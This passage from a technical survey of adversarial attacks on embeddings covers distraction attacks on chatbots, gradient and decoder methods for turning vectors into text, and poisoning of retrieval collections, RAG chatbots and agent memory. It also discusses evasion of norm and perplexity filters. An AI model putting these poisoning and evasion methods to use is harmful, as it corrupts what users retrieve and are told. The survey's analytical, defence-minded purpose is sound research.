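| Math, GPT-4 | 98.3% | 27.0% | 36.8% | 72.6% |
| Commonsense QA, GPT-3.5 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 69.1% | 48.7% |
| Commonsense QA, GPT-4 | 82.8% | 57.5% | 65.5% | 30.6% |

Some of the errors overstate the attack's success and others understate it. For Commonsense QA, the accuracies under attack are identical to those for GSM8K on all five models, which suggests a copying mistake. The goal-guided paper has three discrepancies of 2.7 to 4.7 points among its 28 success rates.

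The clean accuracies are also doubtful. The target-driven paper gives 77.82% for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, which is impossible for 300 questions scored once, since 233 correct answers make 77.67% and 234 make 78.00%. The figure might be an average of several runs or come from a larger sample. In the goal-guided paper, the smallest Llama 2 model solves 79% of the Math problems and GPT-4 at most 45%. GPT-4 was much the stronger model, so the two were probably given different problems or scored differently, and comparisons between victim models mean little.

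### Do these attacks beat simpler ones?

Both papers claim higher success rates on GPT-3.5 than existing attacks. They report results for six of these: BertAttack, DeepWordBug, TextFooler, TextBugger, StressTest and CheckList. They also name a seventh, but it is the benchmark that supplied the other six. On Math, the target-driven paper reports 81% success for token manipulation, compared with 33–49% for the existing attacks.

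In the same paper's main results, token manipulation succeeded on only 32% of Math questions against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a lower rate than any of the six competing attacks. Those results would also put it behind two of the six on SQuAD and four on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues say they used an older ChatGPT-3.5 for the comparison to match the benchmark. If the choice of version can move the success rate from 32% to 81%, the ranking is weak evidence of how well the method works.

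The goal-guided paper's comparison has a similar problem. The figures it gives for its own attack match its results on text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, for which it reports 45% success on Math. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate was 30%, below the 33% for BertAttack.

The rival attacks may also have had a harder task. In *PromptRobust*, the study behind the benchmark, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) alter the instruction that comes before a question, such as a request to solve the following problem, and each altered instruction has to work for a whole set of questions. Zhang and colleagues instead write a new text for each question. Zhu and colleagues also took their 160 maths problems from a DeepMind dataset, while Zhang and colleagues cite a different collection, MATH.

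The rivals' Math results in the two papers do not look like independent measurements. These are the accuracies that GPT-3.5 retained under each attack:

| Attack | Goal-guided paper | Target-driven paper |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 14.82% | 44.82% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.36% | 48.36% |
| TextFooler | 16.80% | 46.80% |
| TextBugger | 17.75% | 47.75% |
| StressTest | 19.59% | 39.59% |
| CheckList | 16.90% | 36.90% |

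The first four differ by exactly 30 points and the last two by exactly 20. Two separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern. A correction to the earlier table or a mistake in the later one is more likely, and either would change how far ahead the new attacks are.

### Does the vector or the inserted text do the work?

Neither paper shows that the embedding calculation matters. That would require comparing the candidate text nearest to z* with one picked at random from the same pool. The target-driven paper has no ablation, meaning a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The goal-guided paper has one, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success on GSM8K was 48% for the full method, 29% when the sentence went into a random position, and 18% when random synonyms replaced the subject, verb and object.

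Neither of these results tests the Mahalanobis theory. The first conflicts with the paper's appendix, where Zhang and colleagues conclude from one example that the position hardly matters. The second suggests that the added sentence works better when it has the same subject as the question.

The paper's search over its two settings is more informative. Success on GSM8K was 26% at a cosine target of 0.1 and peaked at 46% at 0.5. Targets of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 all gave about 42%. With roughly 216 correctly answered questions, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the peak at 0.5 may be noise, but barely related sentences probably are less effective. Success also fell from 48% to 22% as the researchers allowed the added sentence's key words to drift further from the question's. They explain that the model ignores text that is too far from the question, which is sensible but hard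 to reconcile with a theory in which greater distance does more damage.

Ordinary distraction explains these patterns without any covariance matrix. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school maths problems. They built the sentences from templates, without optimisation, and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. The accuracy of code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, fell from 95% to 72%. It was 63% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was unrelated. Sentences that mentioned a character from the problem also did more harm than those that did not. The goal-guided attack builds in this kind of overlap by reusing the question's subject.

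Shi and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, one of the models in the goal-guided paper. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, a success rate of about 15% by Zhang and colleagues' formula. The goal-guided attack reached 48% on GSM8K. The gap could mean that choosing the sentence by its embedding helps, but Shi and colleagues used easier problems and gave the model a worked example, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. When they tried different added sentences on each problem, the model answered correctly every time on only 9% of the problems. An attacker who could test many ordinary sentences and keep one that worked would therefore succeed on almost 90% of the problems the model normally solves.

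Some of the goal-guided attack's successes may not be errors by the model. In its main example, a cobbler mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour and works 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday and 3 hours on Friday, for a total of 105 pairs. The added sentence has the cobbler "obviate the need to go to the office on Friday". In three of the six positions tried, the model answered 96, which is the correct total without Friday. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sentence is irrelevant because cobblers do not work in offices, but a careful reader could well take it to mean that the cobbler has Friday off. The misinformation attack has the same weakness, because one of its inserted texts tells the model to play a jester who enjoys making people laugh, and an odd answer to the maths problem that follows could be the result of following that instruction.

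Later work confirms that irrelevant text alone can greatly reduce accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single irrelevant clause reduced language models' accuracy on maths problems by up to 65%. Models that reason at length before answering are less affected, but *DAGGER* (2026) found that they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points when distractors were added, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models.

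## How is a chosen vector turned into text?

An attacker who can write to the database stores the calculated vector as it is. Anyone else has to find text whose embedding lies near it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) formalises a closely related task, recovering a text from its embedding e, as finding the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e),

where φ is the encoder. If e came from a real text, a perfect answer exists. If e came from an optimisation, there may be no good answer.

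### Why no sentence may fit

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about 10¹³⁵ forms. That is too many to search exhaustively but far too few to cover a 768-dimensional space densely. Even if their embeddings were spread evenly over the unit sphere, a random point would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.74 with the nearest one. Real embeddings crowd together, so coverage is better near ordinary text and worse elsewhere. A vector close to a search query is easy to match with text, because the attacker can copy the query's words.

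Attackers with access to the model could also optimise the token vectors freely and then replace each one with the nearest entry in the model's lookup table. This tends to fail. A small perturbation rounds back to the original text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports perturbations that substantially changed a model's internal representations but left every recovered token the same. A larger perturbation fails because of the error that rounding introduces. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that moving an optimised vector to the nearest token often shifted it far enough to break the attack.

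### Swapping one token at a time

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, never leaves the set of real texts. It starts from a text and swaps one token for another. Suppose token a has the vector e_a in the lookup table, and g is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to that vector. Replacing a with b then changes the objective by approximately

(e_b − e_a)ᵀg.

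This is the same linear score change wᵀδ, except that δ must now be the difference between two entries in the table. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g at every position, enough to estimate the effect of all 975,000 possible swaps in the 30-token passage. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step.

The original version swapped characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled a news classifier by changing 4.18% of the characters on average. When they required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label, the attack still worked on more than 90% of the articles. Swapping words was much harder. They allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial sentences,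 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

The estimate is also rough. When Su and colleagues applied it to dense retrieval, the swap with the highest estimate was truly the best one only 9% of the time, and the best one was among the top ten estimates 58% of the time. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the encoder on each one. HotFlip attacks on retrieval usually draw the shortlist from one randomly chosen position, so they can waste steps on a position where no swap helps. Su and colleagues draw it from all positions, and when no candidate helps, they try the next-ranked ones.

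GASLITE, a later attack on dense retrieval, also searches over tokens with gradients, and *TROPT* (2026) brings many such optimisers into one framework. The resulting text can be a strange mixture of languages and scripts, as HotFlip documents often were when *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested them against recent retrievers built on large language models. The text's embedding can also be much further from the target query than the chosen vector is. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) placed vectors at a cosine of about 0.98 to a target query, but the texts that HotFlip found for the same purpose averaged 0.771.

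### Replacing words with probabilities

The attack by Guo and colleagues, GBDA, postpones the choice of words. For each position i it keeps a list of scores Θᵢ, one for every token in the vocabulary, and turns them into probabilities. Drawing a token at random from these probabilities has no useful gradient, so GBDA uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise n to each score and computes the weights

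πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + nᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + nᵢᵥ)/T).

At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on a single token. The model then receives something close to real text, and the attacker can still follow the gradient. GBDA adjusts Θ to minimise

ℓ + λ₁·NLL + λ₂·(1 − BERTScore).

The first term, ℓ, is the margin by which the correct label still leads. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable the text is under a language model. BERTScore compares the new text with the original token by token, using vectors that take context into account. After 100 optimisation steps, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels. This takes about 20 seconds per text.

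Guo and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of BERT on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, from 95.1% to 2.5%. The altered stories had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the originals, as measured by a separate encoder. Tokens can regroup when the attacker writes them out as text. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokeniser then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected only about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies take it into account.

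The fluency penalty visibly changes the output. In a story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, GBDA without the penalty produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage". With the penalty, it used real words but changed the story so that the talks were with Barcelona. The similarity penalty doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives either. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence about pesticide limits followed from another. GBDA replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value", and the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably the right answer after that edit.

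### Pointing perturbations at real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, keep the perturbation continuous but limit its directions. For a word with vector e_a, they take the ten nearest words in the vocabulary and define the direction to each as

d_k = (e_k − e_a)/‖e_k − e_a‖.

The perturbation to each word is a weighted sum, δ = Σ α_k d_k, where d_k is the unit vector from the word's embedding to that of its k-th neighbour. The method makes each weight α_k proportional to d_kᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss. This is HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss from swapping in the neighbour, divided by the distance to it. To recover a text, the method takes the word with the largest perturbation and replaces it with its highest-weighted neighbour.

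Without this limit, the perturbations hardly pointed toward any particular word. In a test on grammatical errors, the closest match for the perturbation of "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY". With the limit, it was "play", the correct word. The limit also did not hurt the accuracy of classifiers trained on perturbed inputs, the use Sato and colleagues had in mind. The error rate on film reviews was 6.08% with the limit and 6.12% without it.

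Some of the recovered texts are convincing attacks, such as a hostile review that the classifier labeled positive after "this" became "that". Others are unconvincing because the substitution can change the review's true label, as when "worse" replaces "better". Since δ combines ten directions, no word lies exactly at its endpoint, so the recovered text still differs from the calculated perturbation. *SemAttack* (2022) corrects this difference after each gradient step by moving each token to the nearest one in a list of acceptable substitutes, then takes the next step from there.

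### Training a model to write the text

An attacker can train a model to turn vectors into text instead of searching for it. In Vec2Text, the method from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, one network writes a first guess from the target embedding. A second network then rewrites the guess, using the target, the guess, the guess's own embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the method to commercial encoders and stops rewriting when the cosine similarity between the guess's embedding and the target no longer improves. The attacker needs the encoder's outputs but not its weights.

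*Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?* (Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon, 2024) examined this as a way to poison search collections. According to *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker computes the vector closest to a set of training queries and decodes it. This vector is a compromise between many texts, but the networks learned from embeddings of single texts, so the decoded passage's embedding may be some distance from the target vector.

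Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, combine a decoder of this kind with a learned perturbation. Their attacker knows the encoder but none of the queries. To get a useless document near the top of users' results, the attacker takes a document that already ranks well and writes a nonsensical one with nearly the same embedding.

They first train a reconstruction model R to recover each token of a document from its contextual vector, the one the encoder gives that token after mixing in the words around it. On Wikipedia passages that R had not seen, it recovered 98–99% of tokens. Then, for each target document with token vectors e, they train a small network φ from scratch to minimise

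‖φ(e) − e‖² − min(CE, 5),

where the squared distance is averaged over the coordinates. CE, the cross-entropy, grows as R becomes less likely to recover the original tokens from φ(e). The first term keeps the vectors in place and the second pushes the words away from the original. Without the cap, the optimiser could keep increasing CE at the expense of the distance. A cross-entropy of 5 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for the original word, so there is little reason to go further.

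Li and Lupart attacked SimLM, a dense retriever, on six datasets, using up to 100 queries from each. For every query they took the top-ranked document, wrote an adversarial counterpart and added it to the collection. They counted the attack as successful if the new document outranked the lowest-ranked relevant one.

| Dataset | Success: random noise | Success: HotFlip | Success: new attack | Top ten: HotFlip | Top ten: new attack | Seconds: HotFlip | Seconds: new attack |
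|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 74% | 90% | 98% | 68% | 43% | 512 | 120 |
| TREC DL 20 | 68% | 78% | 96% | 62% | 50% | 450 | 116 |
| Natural Questions | 6% | 56% | 42% | 77% | 49% | 588 | 128 |
| Quora | 0% | 14% | 4% | 53% | 32% | 137 | 97 |
| FiQA | 48% | 66% | 76% | 58% | 37% | 770 | 139 |
| Touché-2020 | 41% | 67% | 99% | 45% | 42% | 231 | 102 |

The success rates of 96–99% are misleadingly high because an attack only has to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant document to succeed. Queries in TREC DL 19 have 95 relevant documents on average, so the lowest-ranked one is often far down the list, and even random noise beats it 74% of the time. On Touché-2020, random noise succeeded on 41% of queries without once reaching the top ten. The top-ten results are more informative, and by that measure HotFlip beat the new attack on all six datasets. The new attack is about four times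 faster than HotFlip overall, but only 1.4 times faster on Quora's short questions.

A document with exactly the same embedding as the top result would always reach the top ten. The new documents reached the top ten for only 32–50% of queries, which roughly indicates how much the attack loses when it turns a vector into text. One likely reason for this loss is that the training objective compares e with φ(e), not with the embedding that the encoder assigns to the finished text.

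Li and Lupart also tried the attack without any target ranking. They clustered a collection and wrote an adversarial counterpart to the document nearest each cluster's centre. On Touché-2020, adding about 38 documents, or 0.01% of the collection, was enough for a high success rate. Fine-tuning SimLM on 7,000 of the adversarial documents reduced the success of the original attack by only 7.9% in relative terms.

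### ChameleonAttack and the bound on text attacks

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ChameleonAttack, which adds a few tokens to the input of models that judge financial news. Like GBDA, it replaces each added token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary and minimises a loss that measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants.

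Their theoretical result is that the lowest loss over distributions, L*_C, is never above the lowest loss over actual tokens, L*_D:

L*_C ≤ L*_D.

A token can be treated as a distribution over the vocabulary that puts all its weight on one entry. The relaxed inputs therefore include every text, so the minimum over them cannot be higher than the minimum over texts.

The practical difficulty is getting back from distributions to tokens. ChameleonAttack gradually forces the distributions to concentrate, keeping only the S largest weights at each position, with

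S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong).

With two wrong tokens, S is 7.4, and the method keeps seven weights 61% of the time and eight otherwise. With no wrong tokens, S is 1 and each distribution has become a single token. The resulting tokens are often gibberish, so a fine-tuned language model rewrites them as ordinary prose.

The headline success rate of 93.4% is the best of 32 results. It comes from positive news tweets judged by FinBERT, a model for financial sentiment. The other results range from 84.5% to 93.3%, and in every case ChameleonAttack beat the five competing attacks. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, attacking FinBERT on a set of financial news sentences:

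| Version | Success | Naturalness (1–5) | Similarity to original (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| No rewriting | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Most likely token at each position, no gradual concentration | 72.8% | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Random search instead of gradients | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

The last row shows that fluent additions alone do little, so the optimisation matters. This kind of evidence is missing for the Mahalanobis attacks on chatbots. The table can't show whether the original labels were still correct after the additions. A language model assigned the naturalness scores, and the similarity scores are cosines between embeddings, which can stay high even when an added phrase reverses a sentence's sentiment.

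### What the bound says about safety

The same argument applies to attacks on the embedding itself. For a linear score, no text whose embedding lies in the ellipsoid of radius ε around x can change the score by more than ε√(wᵀΣw). If that is too little to flip the label, no such text can flip it, and there is no need to search for one.

The guarantee holds only if the continuous region contains every text the attacker could use. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) perturbs the vector of each token in a prompt within a small ball, and contrasts this with attacks that append new tokens. The ball contains no prompts with appended tokens, so the worst perturbation inside it does not bound the effect of appending tokens. The guarantee also requires the true continuous optimum, which gradient steps through a deep network may miss.

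Even a valid bound may be uninformative, because real edits are large in Mahalanobis distance. The earlier example was a unit-length encoder with 768 dimensions and a standard deviation of about 0.031 per axis. If the variance is the same in every direction, a limit of ε = 1 allows only embeddings with a cosine of at least 0.9995 to the original, which rules out all but trivial edits. An edit that lowers the cosine to 0.98 has a Mahalanobis length of 6.4. A limit wide enough to include it lets the score move by up to 6.4 standard deviations, which is more than most classifiers could withstand. The bound then rules out almost nothing, although actual texts may move the score far less.

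If a text search finds a text that fools the system, the system is vulnerable, but a search can also fail on a vulnerable system. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that failure is informative if the paraphrases an attacker tries are dense enough. If every point of a slightly smaller region lies within a tenth of the limit η from one of them, then in the linear approximation the best paraphrase achieves at least 80% of the continuous maximum. But the number of random candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a paraphrase can vary, and is on the order of 10³² for 32 directions. Candidates along the single most damaging direction would be enough, if an attacker could find paraphrases there.

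*MEMSAD* (2026) shows that finding the best token sequence that is retrieved and also stays below a detector's threshold is NP-hard, whereas the continuous version is tractable within any region where the network is linear. This worst-case result doesn't protect a particular system, and better heuristics keep finding more successful attacks. Su and colleagues' search raised the success rate against ANCE, a dense retriever, by 15 and 17 percentage points over HotFlip on two collections, so testing with HotFlip alone would have made the retriever look considerably safer than it was.

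### Does the text still look normal?

No published work seems to have measured the Mahalanobis distances of both a vector chosen under a covariance limit and the text that later stands in for it. The geometry suggests that much of the vector's plausibility is lost in the conversion to text. If the text's embedding misses the target by an error r, its perturbation is δ + r, whose Mahalanobis length can be as large as ε + √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r). The HotFlip texts had a cosine of 0.771 to the target, which corresponds to an error with a Euclidean length of 0.68. In the 768-dimensional example with equal variances, an error of that size has a Mahalanobis length of about 22, far more than any ε near 1.

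Although the realised vector is the embedding of some text, it may still lie unusually far from the corpus mean. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) trained a generator to approximate the region where embeddings of natural text lie, then measured how far the embeddings of film reviews fell from it. Reviews with random synonym swaps were about as close as the originals, while adversarially altered reviews were clearly farther away on every model tested. The measure was not a Mahalanobis distance and the encoders were classifiers, but the result suggests that searching for a damaging text, more than the editing itself, pushes embeddings out of the normal range.

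In search, a poisoned document that succeeds may be harder to detect from its vector. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that a test on embeddings alone risks confusing poisoned documents with relevant ones, because both are close to the targeted query.

Fluency helps against a separate set of defenses, which check the text itself. Many defenders filter by perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Li and Lupart's documents had average perplexities of 159 to 522, compared with 6,000 to 59,000 for HotFlip's. Despite their lower perplexity, they were still nonsense, and experts judged that 93% of a sample did not express the same information as the document they imitated. A perplexity filter reduced ChameleonAttack's success rate only from 92.5% to 88.0%, while that of GCG, a HotFlip-style attack, fell from 75.4% to 60.5%. Human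 readers are harder to fool than filters, but they also flag fluent text less often. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), annotators flagged 14.7% of fluent adversarial documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of those from an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG.

Requiring fluent text reduces some attacks' success much more than others'. ChameleonAttack lost 0.6 points of success when it rewrote its tokens as prose, whereas HotFlip almost never succeeded under Ebrahimi and colleagues' rules for preserving meaning. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead build naturalness into the search. They search among the inputs of a generative network trained to produce realistic text, so each candidate is text the network could generate.

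None of these objectives contains a covariance term. In principle, an attacker could easily add the Mahalanobis penalty described for nonlinear encoders to GBDA as a fourth term, alongside fluency and similarity. The attacker would then be optimising the plausibility of the finished text's embedding, up to the small error of the Gumbel-softmax approximation, rather than the plausibility of a vector that may not match any text.

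## How do these attacks change search results?

An attacker who adds documents to a search collection succeeds when users see them. Most studies therefore report top-k success, the share of queries for which at least one planted document appears among the first k results. A planted vector can rank in the top k because it has a very large norm, points in the same direction as the query vectors, or lies near the center of the stored vectors.

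### Long vectors

If a system ranks by dot product, a document's score is ‖x‖‖q‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the document's embedding x and the query's embedding q. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues attacked such systems with 50-token passages. They searched for the passages with the largest average dot product with a set of sample queries, swapping one token at a time as HotFlip does. To plant several passages, they clustered the sample queries with k-means, which groups nearby vectors, and searched for one passage per cluster.

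One such passage, added to 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, reached the top 20 for 84% of unseen questions when the encoder was Contriever, a popular model trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers. DPR, the encoder by Karpukhin and colleagues, was much more resistant. One passage had no effect on it, and with 50 passages the attack succeeded on 19% of questions. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every single-vector encoder tested.

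Vector length probably explains much of Contriever's weakness. A single vector can't point close to many different queries at once, so a search for a high average dot product tends to lengthen the vector instead. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, measured this on a small collection of arguments. With Contriever, planted passages had an average norm of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. A vector that long needs a cosine of only 0.2 with the query to score as high as a normal passage of average length that points in exactly the query's direction. With Dragon+, a newer encoder, the planted passages' vectors were only 8% longer than normal ones (70.87 against 65.65), and the attack had little effect. They report norms for just these two encoders, so the evidence linking length to weakness is only suggestive.

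Researchers who reproduced the attack largely confirmed the original success rates. The main exception was a version of Contriever fine-tuned on search queries, where one passage succeeded on 48% of questions. The published figure was 0.5%, which they suspect is a misprint. They also cut the time to write a passage from four hours to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its average embedding. This loses nothing in principle, because the average dot product of a passage's embedding with the query embeddings equals its dot product with their average.

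Zhong and colleagues proposed a defence that shortens every passage vector longer than a limit α to length α. They tested it on Contriever with 50 planted passages.

| Limit on length | Normal accuracy (top 20) | Attack success (top 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 99.4% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 7.2% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.50 | 52.2% | 0.2% |
| Cosine ranking | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Clipping embedding norms at 1.75 almost eliminates the attack and lowers normal accuracy by 3.3 points. But the attacker optimised the tested passages for unclipped scores. Zhong and colleagues do not report rerunning the search against the clipped ranking, where an attacker would have to focus entirely on the embedding's direction.

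Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tried an adaptive attack against a related defence, which deletes every passage whose vector is longer than the longest normal one. This filter removed the passages from their standard attack, GASLITE, so they added a penalty on vector length to the attacker's objective. With the filter in place, the new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries on the fine-tuned version of Contriever, while earlier attacks scored about zero. An attacker can satisfy a limit on vector length on this encoder, but the attack then succeeds much less often. Most current encoders produce vectors of length 1, so a length filter can't detect attacks on them.

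Some poisoned passages do not have unusual lengths. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can also tamper with the retriever's training data. They put grammatical mistakes into 20% of the training pairs, so that the encoder learned to match faulty questions with faulty passages. They then added similar mistakes to 10,000 passages in a collection of 21 million. When users' questions contained mistakes, one of these passages reached the top five results for 9% to 52% of questions, depending on the dataset. For grammatically correct questions, the figure was 1.5% or less.

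The faulty passages had about the same norms as clean ones, so a filter based on norm would miss them. However, Long and colleagues computed these norms with GPT-2, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the retriever's own vectors. The result is still plausible, because the passages are ordinary text with a few wrong words and the attack works by changing the encoder.

### Aiming at the average query

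When every vector has length 1, only direction matters. Ben-Tov and Sharif look for a passage p that maximises

q̄ᵀE(p), where q̄ is the average embedding of the targeted queries

and E(p) is the passage's embedding. For unit vectors, the best possible direction is q̄ itself, and the average cosine it achieves equals ‖q̄‖. The square of that length is the average cosine between two of the targeted queries, counting each query's pairing with itself. If the queries have an average cosine of 0.49 with one another, a single vector can reach an average cosine of 0.7 with them. If their average cosine is 0.09, it can reach only 0.3. Queries about one subject are therefore much easier to capture than a mixture.

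Each GASLITE passage is a fixed message, such as a negative statement about Harry Potter, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The search for these tokens builds on HotFlip with three changes. It averages the gradient over 50 random variations of the text to better estimate each swap's effect, changes up to 20 tokens per round, and discards sequences that would split into different tokens when written out as text. Removing any one of these changes reduced the attack's success by 5–16%.

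Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders, five that rank by cosine and four that rank by dot product, on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. They varied how much the attacker knows about the queries.

| What the attacker has | Passages planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for every query tested, on all nine encoders |
| Half of the queries on one subject | 10 (0.0001% of the collection) | Top ten for more than half of the other queries on that subject, on six of nine encoders |
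| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 100 (0.001%) | Top ten for 5–20% of new queries, on most encoders |

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because copying the query into a passage put that passage in the top ten for 31–96% of queries. In the second setting, copying failed on every encoder except Contriever. All attacks with ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly all queries, so the encoders differ mainly in how high the passages rank.

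They also calculated how well an attacker would do by storing the average query vectors directly, without finding text to match them. GASLITE's text achieved most of that success in the ten-passage setting. Li and Lupart's decoded documents, by contrast, often missed the top ten, although they imitated the first result. Gradient search therefore seems able to keep most of a vector's effect when the message can end in 100 meaningless tokens.

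The attack also worked outside the benchmark. Ben-Tov and Sharif placed ten of the passages at random points in the first of the seven Harry Potter books and loaded all seven into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves passages for a language model. They had written the passages for MS MARCO queries, and the application split the books into chunks in its own way. A planted passage was still among the three retrieved chunks for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about the character. Without the optimised tokens, the planted message was retrieved for 5% of questions and changed no answers. In another test, ten passages for a fictitious phone brand reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. The iPhone, which the collection mentioned in some 115,000 passages, appeared there about as often.

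Newer encoders built on language models were not much more robust. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a retriever based on ModernBERT, and both were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine models. Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more robust.

GASLITE's passages automatically meet a norm constraint on encoders that produce unit vectors, but a perplexity filter on the text caught the standard passages. When the attackers shortened the optimised part to ten tokens or added perplexity to the objective, the attack kept most of its success on the encoder E5 despite the filter.

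### Are some embedding spaces easier to attack?

E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, although both rank by cosine. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to anisotropy, which they measure as the average cosine between random pairs of texts. Before any optimisation, the attacker's messages had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated queries on E5, against 0.016 on MiniLM. The more anisotropic encoders in their comparison tended to be more vulnerable. They also found that dot-product models were more vulnerable than cosine models overall, and that the attack worked better as the planted vectors grew longer.

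The dot-product finding has a clear mechanism, which is length. The anisotropy finding needs more care, because a high cosine with everything helps the attacker's competitors too. Suppose queries and documents share a mean of length m and vary equally in all directions around it. A unit vector along the mean has an average cosine of m with the queries, whereas a random document has m². The attacker's lead is m(1 − m), and in standard deviations of the document scores it is

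m√(d(1 − m)/(1 + m)).

With 768 dimensions, the planted vector's lead is 4.3 standard deviations at an offset of 0.19 (the smallest that Ren and colleagues measured), 8.0 at 0.5, and 6.5 at 0.86 (their largest). The lead grows with the offset up to about 0.62 and then shrinks, because the documents also cluster around the planted vector's direction.

This model greatly overestimates how well the attack works. If scores followed a bell curve, the tenth-best of 8.8 million documents would be about 4.7 standard deviations above average, so one vector along the mean would enter the top ten on any encoder with an offset above 0.21. In the experiment, one passage aimed at queries on all subjects got into the top ten for practically none of them. Real collections contain a few documents relevant to each query, and these score far higher than a bell curve would predict. The offset may help an attacker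 outrank ordinary documents but make little difference against relevant ones.

Some AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, save notes from earlier conversations and search them by embedding similarity. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets such an agent to save a false note containing a short trigger phrase that resembles a name. When a later query contained the phrase, the false note ranked first 79–98% of the time across three memory systems and three kinds of agent.

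They also optimised the phrase on one encoder and tried it on others. The phrase tended to transfer better to encoders with a high average cosine between random texts, such as E5, and worse to aMPNet, where that average is low. This trend also comes from only a handful of models. Seven of their eight encoders were among Ben-Tov and Sharif's nine, so the study mainly extends the pattern to a second kind of attack, with little new evidence from other encoders. E5 and MiniLM differ in training data and design as well as in geometry. A causal test would have to change one encoder's anisotropy while keeping everything else fixed, and neither study did this.

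The memory attack is unusual in that it deliberately makes embeddings atypical. Its objective pulls texts containing the phrase into a tight cluster and penalises them for coming within a set distance of the centres of normal text, so that ordinary queries don't retrieve the false note by accident. Checking how far embeddings lie from normal clusters would be a natural defence, but Wang and colleagues tested only a perplexity filter and paraphrasing, and the attack survived both to a considerable extent.

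### Vectors in the middle

Unlike the attacks described so far, the Black-Hole Attack by Li and colleagues needs no knowledge of the queries. The attacker must be able to write vectors into the database, where the attack places them at the centre of the stored vectors.

The centre is a good position because it is closer to a typical embedding than other embeddings are. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance between two random embeddings from a 768-dimensional Gaussian averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 78. The squared distance from an embedding to the mean averages 768, so another embedding would have to be almost ten standard deviations closer than usual to be closer than the centre. A vector that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many others is called a hub.

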